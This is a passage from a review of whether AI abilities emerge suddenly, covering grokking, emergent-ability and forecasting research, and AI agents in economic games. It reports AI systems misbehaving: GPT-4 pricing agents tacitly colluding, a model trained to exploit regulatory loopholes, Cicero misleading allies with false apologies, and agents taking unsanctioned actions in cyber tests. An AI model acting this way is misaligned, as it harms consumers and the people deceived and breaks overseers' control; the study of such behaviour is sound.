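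He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* with transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer, which removes the need for a second copy. These networks finished fitting their training data at about 100,000 steps but took more than a million to combine the set-aside facts reliably. When the researchers added training examples that used those facts in combinations, the networks did so within 300,000 steps and learned the same two-step method. The researchers conclude that the method forms early, for the facts with plenty of examples, and that the network then takes a long time to connect the remaining facts to it, so grokking doesn't produce a new way of reasoning. If they are right, developers can often avoid the delay by using better training data.

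They also found a case they call fake grokking. When the extra examples used the set-aside facts only in the second step, accuracy on new combinations still rose late, but the network reached the answer without finding the link (Michelle). They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,000 new facts. A network with the two-step method could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a combination, though not as the second. The network that showed fake grokking memorised the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones at all. Two models can therefore have the same late rise in test accuracy but differ in what they can do with new facts. They tried only a few ways of adding data, and only on this unusual kind of transformer, so it's hard to say how often this happens.

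### Reinforcement learning

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced a much more dramatic jump in an actual language model, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights. They adapted puzzles from Manufactoria, a browser game in which the player builds a machine that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write the machine as a short program in a language invented for the experiment. Before training, it solved none of the test puzzles in the main family, even with 128 attempts at each.

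Ordinary reinforcement learning failed. It compares several attempts at the same puzzle and strengthens the better ones, so it can't improve the model when every attempt earns zero. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The model made some progress but still solved almost no puzzles completely. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

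The model was slow to learn, but this isn't grokking as defined here. The model was failing on its training puzzles throughout the flat period, so there was no gap between fitting and generalising. The distinction hardly matters for the argument about surprise, because someone watching the success rate would have seen a flat line for hundreds of steps and then a jump.

There may have been more warning than the chart suggests. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts, so a success rate just under 1% means about seven solutions per step. If the rate started at 0.01% and doubled every 50 steps, to use made-up numbers, it would take about 330 steps to reach 1% and another 330 to get close to 100%. The first half of that climb would look like failure on an ordinary chart, but a logarithmic chart would show the whole climb as a straight line. The real rate may not have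 grown this regularly, but counting rare successes takes little effort.

It's harder to know in advance which runs will succeed. On a more difficult family of puzzles, partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and the model never solved any of them. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with practice on other puzzles. Practice on recognising patterns led to near-complete mastery of the main family, but practice on comparing numbers, which was about as difficult, did not.

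The researchers had some control over when the jump happened. Reusing the model's earlier successful solutions made it happen sooner but slowed the climb that followed. Showing the model which test cases it had failed also made the jump happen sooner, but somewhat reduced stability.

After such a jump, the model could apply what it had learned to some new problems but not others, so the sudden gain in training was a poor guide to how widely it could use the skill. In another experiment, the model wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls, and its success rate in training jumped to about 70% near step 200. It then succeeded 50–75% of the time on slightly harder versions it had not trained on, and less than 10% of the time on the hardest versions. It could combine skills it had practised separately, such as moving walls and gravity, in 60–70% of cases, but it almost never solved problems whose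 special starting conditions required a new kind of solution.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a real gap between training and test performance in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a single maths problem, about the wind pressure on a sail. Before step 100 it was already solving that problem almost every time, but its average score on six maths benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With a different training problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The model's written working for the training problem eventually became multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, while its answers to test questions remained readable and accurate.

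Wang, Yang and colleagues distinguish this from grokking because the improvement came mainly from the reward and not from weight decay. Some networks grok without weight decay, though, so a better reason is that the curve rises gradually from a good starting point. Before this training, the model already scored 36% on MATH500, one of the benchmarks, and could nearly solve the sail problem. Some of the gain also came from learning to present answers in the right format. Training seems to have drawn out abilities that the model mostly had, so the result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning produces new abilities late and without warning.

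### Resistance to attacks can also arrive late

The strongest claim that grokking is common comes from research on image networks. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) argue in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* that it happens in many practical settings if one looks beyond the usual test set. They tested networks on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed very slightly to cause a mistake.

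Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on a common set of small photographs. It became good at ordinary test images fairly early but remained easy to fool with images altered to mislead it. After about 10,000 training steps it began to resist these attacks, and by 200,000 steps it did almost as well on altered images as on ordinary ones. They call this delayed robustness, and they saw it in several image networks and in a small language model that predicted the next character in Shakespeare.

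Their explanation is geometric. A network of this kind divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a simple linear formula within each one. Late in training, the borders between regions move away from the training examples and gather where the network switches from one answer to another. A small change to an image is then less likely to move it across a border. In their experiments, the density of borders around the data began its final fall before the late improvement, so it could serve as a progress measure. It doesn't require labels, but nobody has shown that it can forecast when the improvement will come.

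In most of these cases, the late improvement was in a different property of the network, not in accuracy on ordinary new examples, so they don't fit the definition of grokking. "Always" is also too strong, because the effect vanished or came much later when the researchers added batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside an image network during training. In the Shakespeare model, the attacks altered the numbers that represent the text inside the network, which someone typing into a chatbot can't do. This type of attack can also fail on a network that isn't robust, if the network's error becomes too flat to guide the attack, so a developer would want to see other attacks fail too.

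Delayed robustness suggests that some late changes are beneficial. If it also occurs in larger systems, extra training could make a model more dependable as well as more capable, and a developer who stopped as soon as test accuracy levelled off would release a more fragile model. A safety test on an early checkpoint could then be too pessimistic. Whether longer training makes language models harder to manipulate is an open question, since resisting tiny changes to an image is very different from refusing a cleverly worded request.

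### What we know about frontier models

The largest model in these experiments has 7 billion weights, and its checkpoints are public. The companies that build the most capable closed models publish scores for finished models but very little about how abilities developed during training. To find strict grokking in one of these closed models, outsiders would need frequent checkpoints, a record of which examples the model had seen and how often, and a test on held-out examples of the same kind, none of which they have.

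There is therefore little direct evidence for the argument's third premise, that frontier systems learn in this way. In its strict form, the premise looks doubtful for ordinary pre-training, because a single pass through the data leaves little room for a model to memorise without generalising. There is much better evidence for the looser claim that particular abilities improve at times that can't be identified from the overall training loss, though that evidence comes from fairly small models.

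Surprises are more likely in later stages of training. Muckatira and colleagues note that frontier developers increasingly pre-train in several stages with different mixes of data, and each change of mix could alter which abilities are improving. In reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues expect performance on the hardest problems, unlike the rest, to stay near zero for hundreds or thousands of steps and then jump. Developers usually train on large mixed collections of problems and report an average, which can hide such a jump just as average loss can. Sun and colleagues recommend tracking the hardest problems separately, but developers can do this only if they have identified those problems beforehand.

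## What benchmarks and forecasts show about sudden gains

Outsiders can't follow a frontier model through its training, but they can see how finished models score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most public evidence for sudden gains comes from comparing these scores, so it concerns jumps between separate models. It is mainly useful for judging whether anyone can predict what the next model will be able to do.

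### The jumps of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known list of sudden gains. They measured scale mainly by training computation, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). On a typical chart, accuracy stays near chance over a wide range of scales, then rises well above it.

GPT-3's jump in arithmetic began at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute (13 billion parameters), while LaMDA, a Google model, needed about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters). Some techniques also helped only larger models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning worked better than asking for the answer directly only at about 10²³ FLOP or more, and fine-tuning on written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

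Flat benchmark scores can mislead people about what larger models will be able to do. For example, in the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

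Model size is a poor guide to when an ability will appear. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be part of the reason. Instruction-following first seemed to need 68 billion parameters, until another team produced similar behaviour with 11 billion. Anyone who had estimated the threshold from the first family of models would have failed to predict the ability in a later, smaller one.

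Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to calling these jumps emergence. They would keep the word for cases where a system forms a new, more compact description of its problem, much as fluid dynamics describes a liquid without tracking each molecule. On this view, a sudden rise in accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. The objection is reasonable, and the rotation circuit in the modular addition network looks like a better candidate than most of the jumps on benchmark charts. For safety, though, the name matters much less than whether anyone could have predicted the gain.

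### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model's loss on each token falls smoothly as its number of parameters, N, grows:

loss(N) = (N / c)^α, with c positive and α negative

The chance of getting one token right is then

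p = e^(−loss(N))

As with a task of k independent steps, the chance of getting a whole answer of k tokens right is

accuracy ≈ pᵏ = e^(−k · loss(N))

The table works this out for an answer of ten tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of tokens right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

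The model gets three more tokens right in the second row than in the first, and whole-answer accuracy rises by about 11 percentage points. Between the last two rows, it gains less than one token, but accuracy rises by about 55 points. Anyone who looked only at the right-hand column would think the model had suddenly become able to do the task.

Short tests make gains look more sudden than they are. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. The test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success.

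Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent, but the formula matched the behaviour of GPT-3 models fairly well. They gave the models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. When only a perfect answer counted, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance (the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer), the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models turned out to be above chance.

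They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that Wei and colleagues had used. More than 92% of the jumps on a hand-labelled list appeared under two scores. One requires an exact match with the right answer. The other gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which on a two-way question is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right answer.

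Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump on purpose. They took image networks whose error in copying pictures fell smoothly as the networks grew, and counted only the pictures copied with error below a fixed cutoff. Measured this way, the networks appeared to acquire the ability suddenly.

This proves that a score can produce a jump, though some jumps may have other causes. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two scores. The number of charts available to search is a better reason for suspicion. At least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues say about a million, which is more than their own figures imply). Some of these would look like jumps by chance.

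### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring might hide gradual gains. On six of their BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was improving at model sizes where the usual scores were still flat. They considered the scoring method an incomplete explanation because it didn't show why the scores jumped where they did or help predict the next jump.

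Smoother scores don't always remove a jump, either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on two large collections of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the right answer all began to improve only once the model's pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level. Forecasters can use scaling laws to predict when a model's loss will reach a given level, but they can't tell at which level improvement begins until they have seen a model cross it.

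The evidence doesn't support the strongest reading of the mirage argument, that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in their paper should be taken to mean this. But according to CSET, the House Science Committee in the US Congress wrote that the paper had "debunked" the earlier work.

In the Windows on Theory post that compared an ability to clearing a hurdle, Boaz Barak accepts the arithmetic but denies that it makes the jump unreal. One mistake early in a chain of reasoning can send the rest off course, and a program is of little use if only nine of its ten essential lines work. A score that improves smoothly is therefore little reassurance if only a fully correct result matters in practice.

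Both sides seem right about different things. If a model's reliability on each step of a ten-step cyberattack rises from 80% to 99%, the threat to defenders changes abruptly, but defenders who had been measuring that reliability would have had some warning.

The defenders would need to know what to measure, though, and CSET notes that researchers devised the smooth scores only after they had seen the jumps. CSET's hardest example for them is an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which teams spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. The model didn't seem to help. It's not obvious which smooth, easily measured score would predict how large a later model would have to be to help.

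Barak similarly argues that even if developers can predict a model's loss exactly, they may not be able to tell which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computation cannot.

### Predicting scores from smaller models

The real test of foresight is to predict a large model's score before training it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. The usual method assumes that a task score y depends on perplexity x, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, through a simple curve:

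y = a · e^(c·x) + b

Researchers choose a, b and c to fit results from small models, then extend the curve to larger ones. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed such a curve closely. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Sudden gains are only one of several reasons why forecasts fail.

The result also depends on seemingly minor details. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell with scale in one project but followed a clean curve in another, which offered more answer choices and also differed in other ways. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project showed no trend, apparently because its models' losses were too similar to reveal one. Lourie and colleagues used models trained by others, and those in the second project had at most 1 billion parameters.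 The researchers acknowledge that better methods may make such predictions much more reliable.

Forecasts of task scores have since improved somewhat. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted curves to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and checked them against models trained with more. Predicting the task score directly from the training computation consistently worked better than predicting the loss from the computation and then the score from the loss.

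This happens because errors in the first stage grow in the second. For the ten-token answer above, predicting a loss of 0.10 per token when the true loss is 0.12 would give a forecast of 37% accuracy instead of 30%. The two-stage curves often fitted the smaller models better than the direct curves did, so a close fit to known results is not a good reason to trust a forecast.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports the same problem within a single training run. The task was HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Curves based on loss and on a task-specific proxy both fitted the first 80,000 steps well. When extended to step 1.4 million, the loss curve missed the true accuracy by about 9 percentage points and the proxy curve by about 0.3.

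A developer with such a proxy could estimate a model's final score after about 6% of its training. But the estimate requires early checkpoints from that same model, and it works only for a task that someone has chosen in advance. Predicting a larger model's abilities from smaller models is harder, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task scores as a challenge.

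### When chance decides

Most charts of performance against model size show a single training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) suspected that this hides variation between runs. At each size, they trained 200 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They trained the networks on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits.

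At many network sizes the results split into two clusters, with some networks handling the longer sums well and others badly. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped once successes outnumbered failures.

This can produce an apparent threshold. Suppose the chance of a successful run is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive model sizes. A team that trains one model at each size has about a one-in-three chance of seeing two failures followed by two successes, in which case it would probably conclude that the ability appears at the third size. Another team using the same recipe might see the ability appear at the second size, or appear and then vanish.

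Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous score, based on the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the networks still fell into two groups. The jumps between models were therefore real rather than an artefact of scoring, even though the underlying probability changed smoothly.

The smallest networks never succeeded. Successes appeared suddenly once a network had three layers, or two attention heads (units that relate different parts of the text) in each layer, well before networks were large enough for most runs to succeed. A forecaster who trained many small networks could therefore learn that an ability was possible before a typical network had it. This is probably the paper's most useful idea for anyone who wants advance warning, although training so many networks quickly gets expensive.

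Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to train hundreds of large language models from scratch, so they took Qwen2.5 models, replaced some of the final weights with random ones, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into one group near 0% accuracy and another at or above 25%, the level of guessing. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at about the guessing level or better.

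Answering in the multiple-choice format is a rather modest ability, and the models that scored near zero were failing at it. The experiment therefore mostly shows that chance determines whether a small model relearns the format, without showing that the same is true of a frontier model learning chemistry.

Average scores in ordinary pre-training vary much less between runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and describes them as highly consistent apart from some outliers. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters. But a single skill can vary between runs even when the average is stable. In the Qwen experiments, training loss formed one smooth cluster across seeds, even though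 MMLU results formed two.

Fine-tuning results vary more, at least on some tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares five seeds on a range of language tests. The variances it reports imply a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and about 0.3 points on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing.

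*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model varied by 7.7 points across three random seeds, more than any change to the data or training recipe achieved. A gap of a few points between two fine-tuned models may therefore be luck, and a developer who tests only one run can't tell.

### A steady index and a sudden test

Overall progress at the frontier has been fairly steady since 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data to September 2026, estimates a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year.

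Epoch AI found that even this average grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which puts the earlier pace at about 8 points a year. Someone extending the old trend in early 2024 would have expected a gain of about 19 points by September 2026, whereas the newer pace implies about 35. A steady trend is useful for forecasting while it lasts, but it can't be used to predict when it will change.

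Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score for a frontier model was 0.50%, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

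The Capabilities Index would normally rise by about seven points in six months. No one could have used that figure to predict a gain of 62 percentage points on this particular test. A predictable average can't show when a particular skill will arrive, because many different skills, arriving in many different orders, could produce the same rise. Ganguli and colleagues found the same problem with average loss, although the average here is made of test scores.

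The ARC-AGI-3 scores rise more smoothly when plotted as odds. If we treat each score as a probability of success, the odds went from about 0.005 in March to about 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September, roughly tripling every month in both periods. This may well be a coincidence, since it rests on three points and a scale chosen after the results were known. In March, only the first point was available, so no one could have known the slope.

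Selection makes such rises look more typical than they are. People build new benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, so the scores start near zero, and a rise from 55% to 60% on a test would attract little attention. The index is therefore a better guide to the general pace of progress, although it is a worse guide to any one ability.

The three ARC-AGI-3 scores belong to three models from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The gains come from new models, new training methods and new harnesses (the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions). None of this is evidence of grokking, which happens within a single training run.

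Changing the harness alone can raise a model's score by 37 points, without any further training. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on another that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working information. Comparisons with earlier models have to use the lower figure. But an evaluator who tests a model with a poor harness may be surprised later by an ability that the model had all along.

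### How forecasters have done

Forecasts recorded in advance are the fairest test of whether people can predict gains, because nobody can choose a scale afterwards to suit their conclusion. CSET describes forecasting competitions with cash prizes that Steinhardt has run for several years. Predictions made in 2021 of language models' benchmark scores in 2022 were far too low on some tasks, but those made in 2022 for 2023 were much more accurate.

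More recent forecasts also seem too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have predicted events unusually well. It reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark performance suggests the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These errors show that people have been surprised, but not that the gains were unforeseeable. Forecasters can guess too low even when progress is smooth, if they underestimate its speed. A forecast that the Capabilities Index would keep rising at its pre-2024 rate, for example, would have fallen further below the actual score every month without any sudden jump. Forecasters who are consistently too low can also correct the error by raising their next estimate.

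The argument's second premise, that nobody can foresee the jump, is therefore too strong for jumps between models, as it was for modular addition. Developers can predict average performance fairly well and some task scores quite accurately. They are much less able to predict when a particular skill will become reliable enough to use, especially if the skill involves many steps or depends on a new training method.

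## Economic games and unexpected strategies

The fourth premise of the argument is that dangerous or strategic abilities can appear without warning. Much of the evidence comes from economic games, in which each participant's pay-off depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Firms play such a game when they set prices, bid in an auction or bargain over a contract. The worry is that a program that has looked ordinary for months learns a strategy that its developers and regulators didn't foresee, such as keeping prices high without an agreement between the firms. This could happen even after release if the developer lets the program keep learning from its sales.

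### How a small change can flip a price

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each earns 50 per period while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it takes the whole market and earns 100 for one period. The other then permanently cuts its price to cost, so neither earns anything afterwards. Economists call this threat of permanent retaliation a grim trigger.

Let δ be the weight that a firm gives to profit one period ahead. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 100 next period is worth 90 now, and the same profit a period later is worth 81. Keeping the price high is then worth

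50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ)

Undercutting is worth 100. Keeping the price high is worth about 98 when the discount factor δ is 0.49, 100 when it is 0.5, and about 102 when it is 0.51. A tiny change in δ can therefore determine whether a price war starts.

Developers usually set δ themselves, but a program can learn other quantities that have the same effect. Suppose δ is fixed at 0.9 and the rival retaliates with probability q. Otherwise, both firms go back to the high price. Keeping the price high is worth 500, while undercutting once is worth

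100 + 450(1 − q)

If the program's estimate of q rises from 10% to 12%, the value of undercutting falls from 505 to 496, and the program should stop undercutting. A regulator who sees only prices would see a sudden change in strategy, even though the estimate changed only slightly. Someone who logged the estimate could have predicted the change in strategy.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

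In the best-known experiment on collusion between pricing algorithms, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs came to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had designed them to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls such cases autonomous algorithmic collusion.

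The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of how much profit each price will eventually bring in each situation. After every period, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit + δ · best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one. The estimates can shift gradually for a long time without changing its usual choice, until a different price has the highest estimate.

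*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) gives the demand formula for this market. If each unit costs 1 to make, the formula implies a price of about 1.47 when the firms compete and about 1.92 when they maximise their joint profit. The higher price raises each firm's profit by about half. If undercutting permanently leads to competitive prices, keeping the higher price is more profitable than undercutting once the discount factor δ reaches about 0.39.

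In practice, Q-learning programs don't follow this threshold exactly. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) varied δ and measured collusion with an index based on the firms' profits, where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. The average index rose from 0.20 at δ = 0.1 to 0.65 at δ = 0.95. More patient programs colluded more, as theory predicts, but on average they didn't switch abruptly between competition and full collusion. Individual runs varied widely, so the average could hide some abrupt changes.

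Economists disagree about whether these programs have learned a strategy. Fish and colleagues report that the programs of Calvano and his co-authors behaved as if they were rewarding and punishing each other. After one cut its price, the other did too, and the punishment faded over several periods. Other high prices may be mistakes. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes grim triggers from "naive collusion", which usually isn't an equilibrium because a firm could gain by changing its price. The same paper cites Abada and Lambin (2023), who attribute apparent collusion to imperfect exploration, meaning that the programs never tried undercutting enough to discover that it was profitable.

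If high prices are a mistake, further learning may lower them, which matters for prediction. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), subtitled "Sure to Fail, Slow to Fall", studies learners that can't remember past moves. How slowly the collusion falls depends on the settings. In one simple game with a learning rate of 0.15, raising δ made the learners take much longer to settle. With a learning rate of 0.05, even raising δ to 0.99 made only a modest difference. An observer could therefore see behaviour stay stable for a long time and then change, without any late generalisation.

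It's also unclear how often firms would get this result in real markets. Q-learning has to try many prices at random before it reaches collusion, which is expensive if the firm charges those prices to real customers. According to *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), newer methods that use neural networks instead of a table can reach high prices much faster, though the outcome depends on the algorithm and the market. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that deep reinforcement learning reached collusion in only some runs.

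### Language models as price-setters

Fish and colleagues put two copies of GPT-4 in charge of competing firms in a similar market. Each period, each copy chose a price after receiving the product's cost, the prices, sales and profits from up to 100 earlier periods, and notes it had written for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or retaliation. The copies could communicate only through their prices, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer.

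The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 periods. One version repeated that long-run profit was the goal. The other pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually means more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices and near-monopoly profits. The second version gave GPT-4 no information it didn't already have. A firm could easily choose the first wording without realising that it would raise prices.

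The models' notes offer a partial explanation. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and most of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers went back to early periods of the runs and replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. When the model chose again, it set substantially higher prices.

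This is good evidence that worries about price wars can cause high prices. It's weaker evidence that these worries explain most of the high prices in the original runs, since only about one sentence in 370 mentioned price wars. An auditor who searched the notes for mentions of price wars would often find none.

The prices changed as GPT-4 received more market history and updated its notes. Its weights stayed fixed during the experiment, so this isn't grokking. The results also don't show that the ability appeared suddenly in training, because Fish and colleagues tested a finished model. They say that what in its training made it avoid price wars remains an open question. They later found similar results with GPT-5.2, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one old model.

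The strategy shouldn't have surprised economists, who have studied collusion through reward and punishment since the 1960s. But it was hard to foresee that a general-purpose chatbot would behave this way when simply asked to make money. Steinhardt's rule of thumb that an ability will probably emerge if it lowers training loss wouldn't have helped much, since nobody had trained GPT-4 for this market.

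### Finding loopholes in rules

A regulation resembles a game in which the regulator moves first and firms then look for the most profitable way to comply. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings of this kind, in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. They told a language model to get the best outcome under the rules, without asking it to look for loopholes, and used reinforcement learning to strengthen the strategies that scored well. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, their software added a rule to close it, so the model had to find another.

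For 32 of the settings, the researchers took a real regulation and removed amendments that closed known loopholes. The trained model rediscovered 61.25% of those loopholes on average. The same model without this training found 53.75% with the same number of tries, so much of the ability was there before training. Training helped more with early attempts. The first strategy the model found matched 44.37% of the known loopholes on average, compared with 33.75% without this training.

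The model may have partly relied on memory, since the historical loopholes came from sources such as news reports and policy documents, some of which it may have read in pre-training. The researchers also tested 20 settings with planted loopholes and 20 fictional versions of those settings. In the fictional settings, 32.6% of the trained model's strategies matched no known loophole. This suggests the model did more than recall, though a strategy that matches no known loophole isn't necessarily a workable one. The results also depend on another language model, which simulated the outcomes and judged the matches. It agreed with the human verdict on 93 of the 100 pairs that people checked.

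The model tended to find loopholes in the same order that regulators had historically dealt with them, and it also found some that proposed reforms would close. If that pattern holds elsewhere, regulators could get some warning by running the same kind of search before they publish a rule. They would need to know how many tries someone else is likely to make, but not when a network will grok.

### Surprises that people remember

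*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems doing something unexpected. Researchers wrote 16 of them first-hand for the collection, and the rest come from public interviews and papers. Several involve games in which players compete, bluff or make alliances, so they are fairly relevant to markets.

In 2017, a poker program called Libratus beat top professionals partly by making enormous bets, sometimes around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Good players had mostly ignored this tactic because they associated it with bad players, but many have since adopted it.

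Cicero, which played the negotiation game Diplomacy, misled people even though it was trained to send messages that matched its plans. When it was about to betray an ally, it generated honest messages about this, but a separate filter rejected them because sending them would hurt its position, so it sent nothing. In the next round, it often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time. Two sensible design choices together produced this concealment, which someone might have predicted by asking what the filter would do with an honest message about a betrayal.

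A smaller experiment used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. Learning programs that ignored their effect on each other betrayed constantly. When researchers made the programs account for how their moves would change the opponent's learning, the programs discovered tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and betrays only after the other player does. A later method discovered extortion strategies that theorists had identified only about ten years earlier. So a fairly simple program can find a strategy that few people would have thought to test for.

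Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. They may be right, but their collection can't show this, because they chose cases in which something surprising happened. Measuring frequency requires counting the uneventful training runs too, and nobody knows how many there were for each case. The UK AI Security Institute counted both kinds of run in a separate set of cyber tests, described by the economist Markus Brunnermeier, and agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That figure applies only to those tests, which disabled the providers' cyber safeguards.

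The accounts are also better evidence of when people noticed a strategy than of when the program learned it. In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to expert commentators but turned out to be brilliant. The commentators had seen only the finished program. David Silver, one of its developers, describes learning through self-play as accumulating millions of small discoveries. Over 40 days of training, a successor called AlphaGo Zero gradually found the standard human opening patterns, then abandoned some of them for its own. Someone studying its checkpoints might have seen the new patterns appear, but it would have been harder to recognise that they were good.

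### Traders that nobody can read

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) applies the AlphaGo example to financial markets. He wrote the paper for the Jackson Hole symposium, an annual meeting of central bankers, and describes its policy discussion as speculative. His central idea is "asymmetric understanding", where an AI trader can predict how people will respond but people systematically misread the trader. This differs from the usual case of one side having more information, because sharing facts alone wouldn't solve it.

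In one of his scenarios, traders arrange their positions so that the central bank later has no good choice but to provide them with money. Like the Go commentators, officials see what happened only afterwards. AI traders might also collude without communicating, which would leave investigators with no messages and no clear evidence of intent.

The paper doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are. Brunnermeier thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. He cites Anand and colleagues (2025), who found that Q-learning programs coordinated more than language models, whose behaviour was varied and unpredictable. Findings about one kind of trader may therefore not apply to another.

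Brunnermeier's concern applies even if the trading system improves slowly, because the people around it could still understand less and less of what it was doing. But a strategy that is mysterious today may soon be widely understood. He points out that the asymmetry in understanding in Go disappeared once commentators worked out the move.

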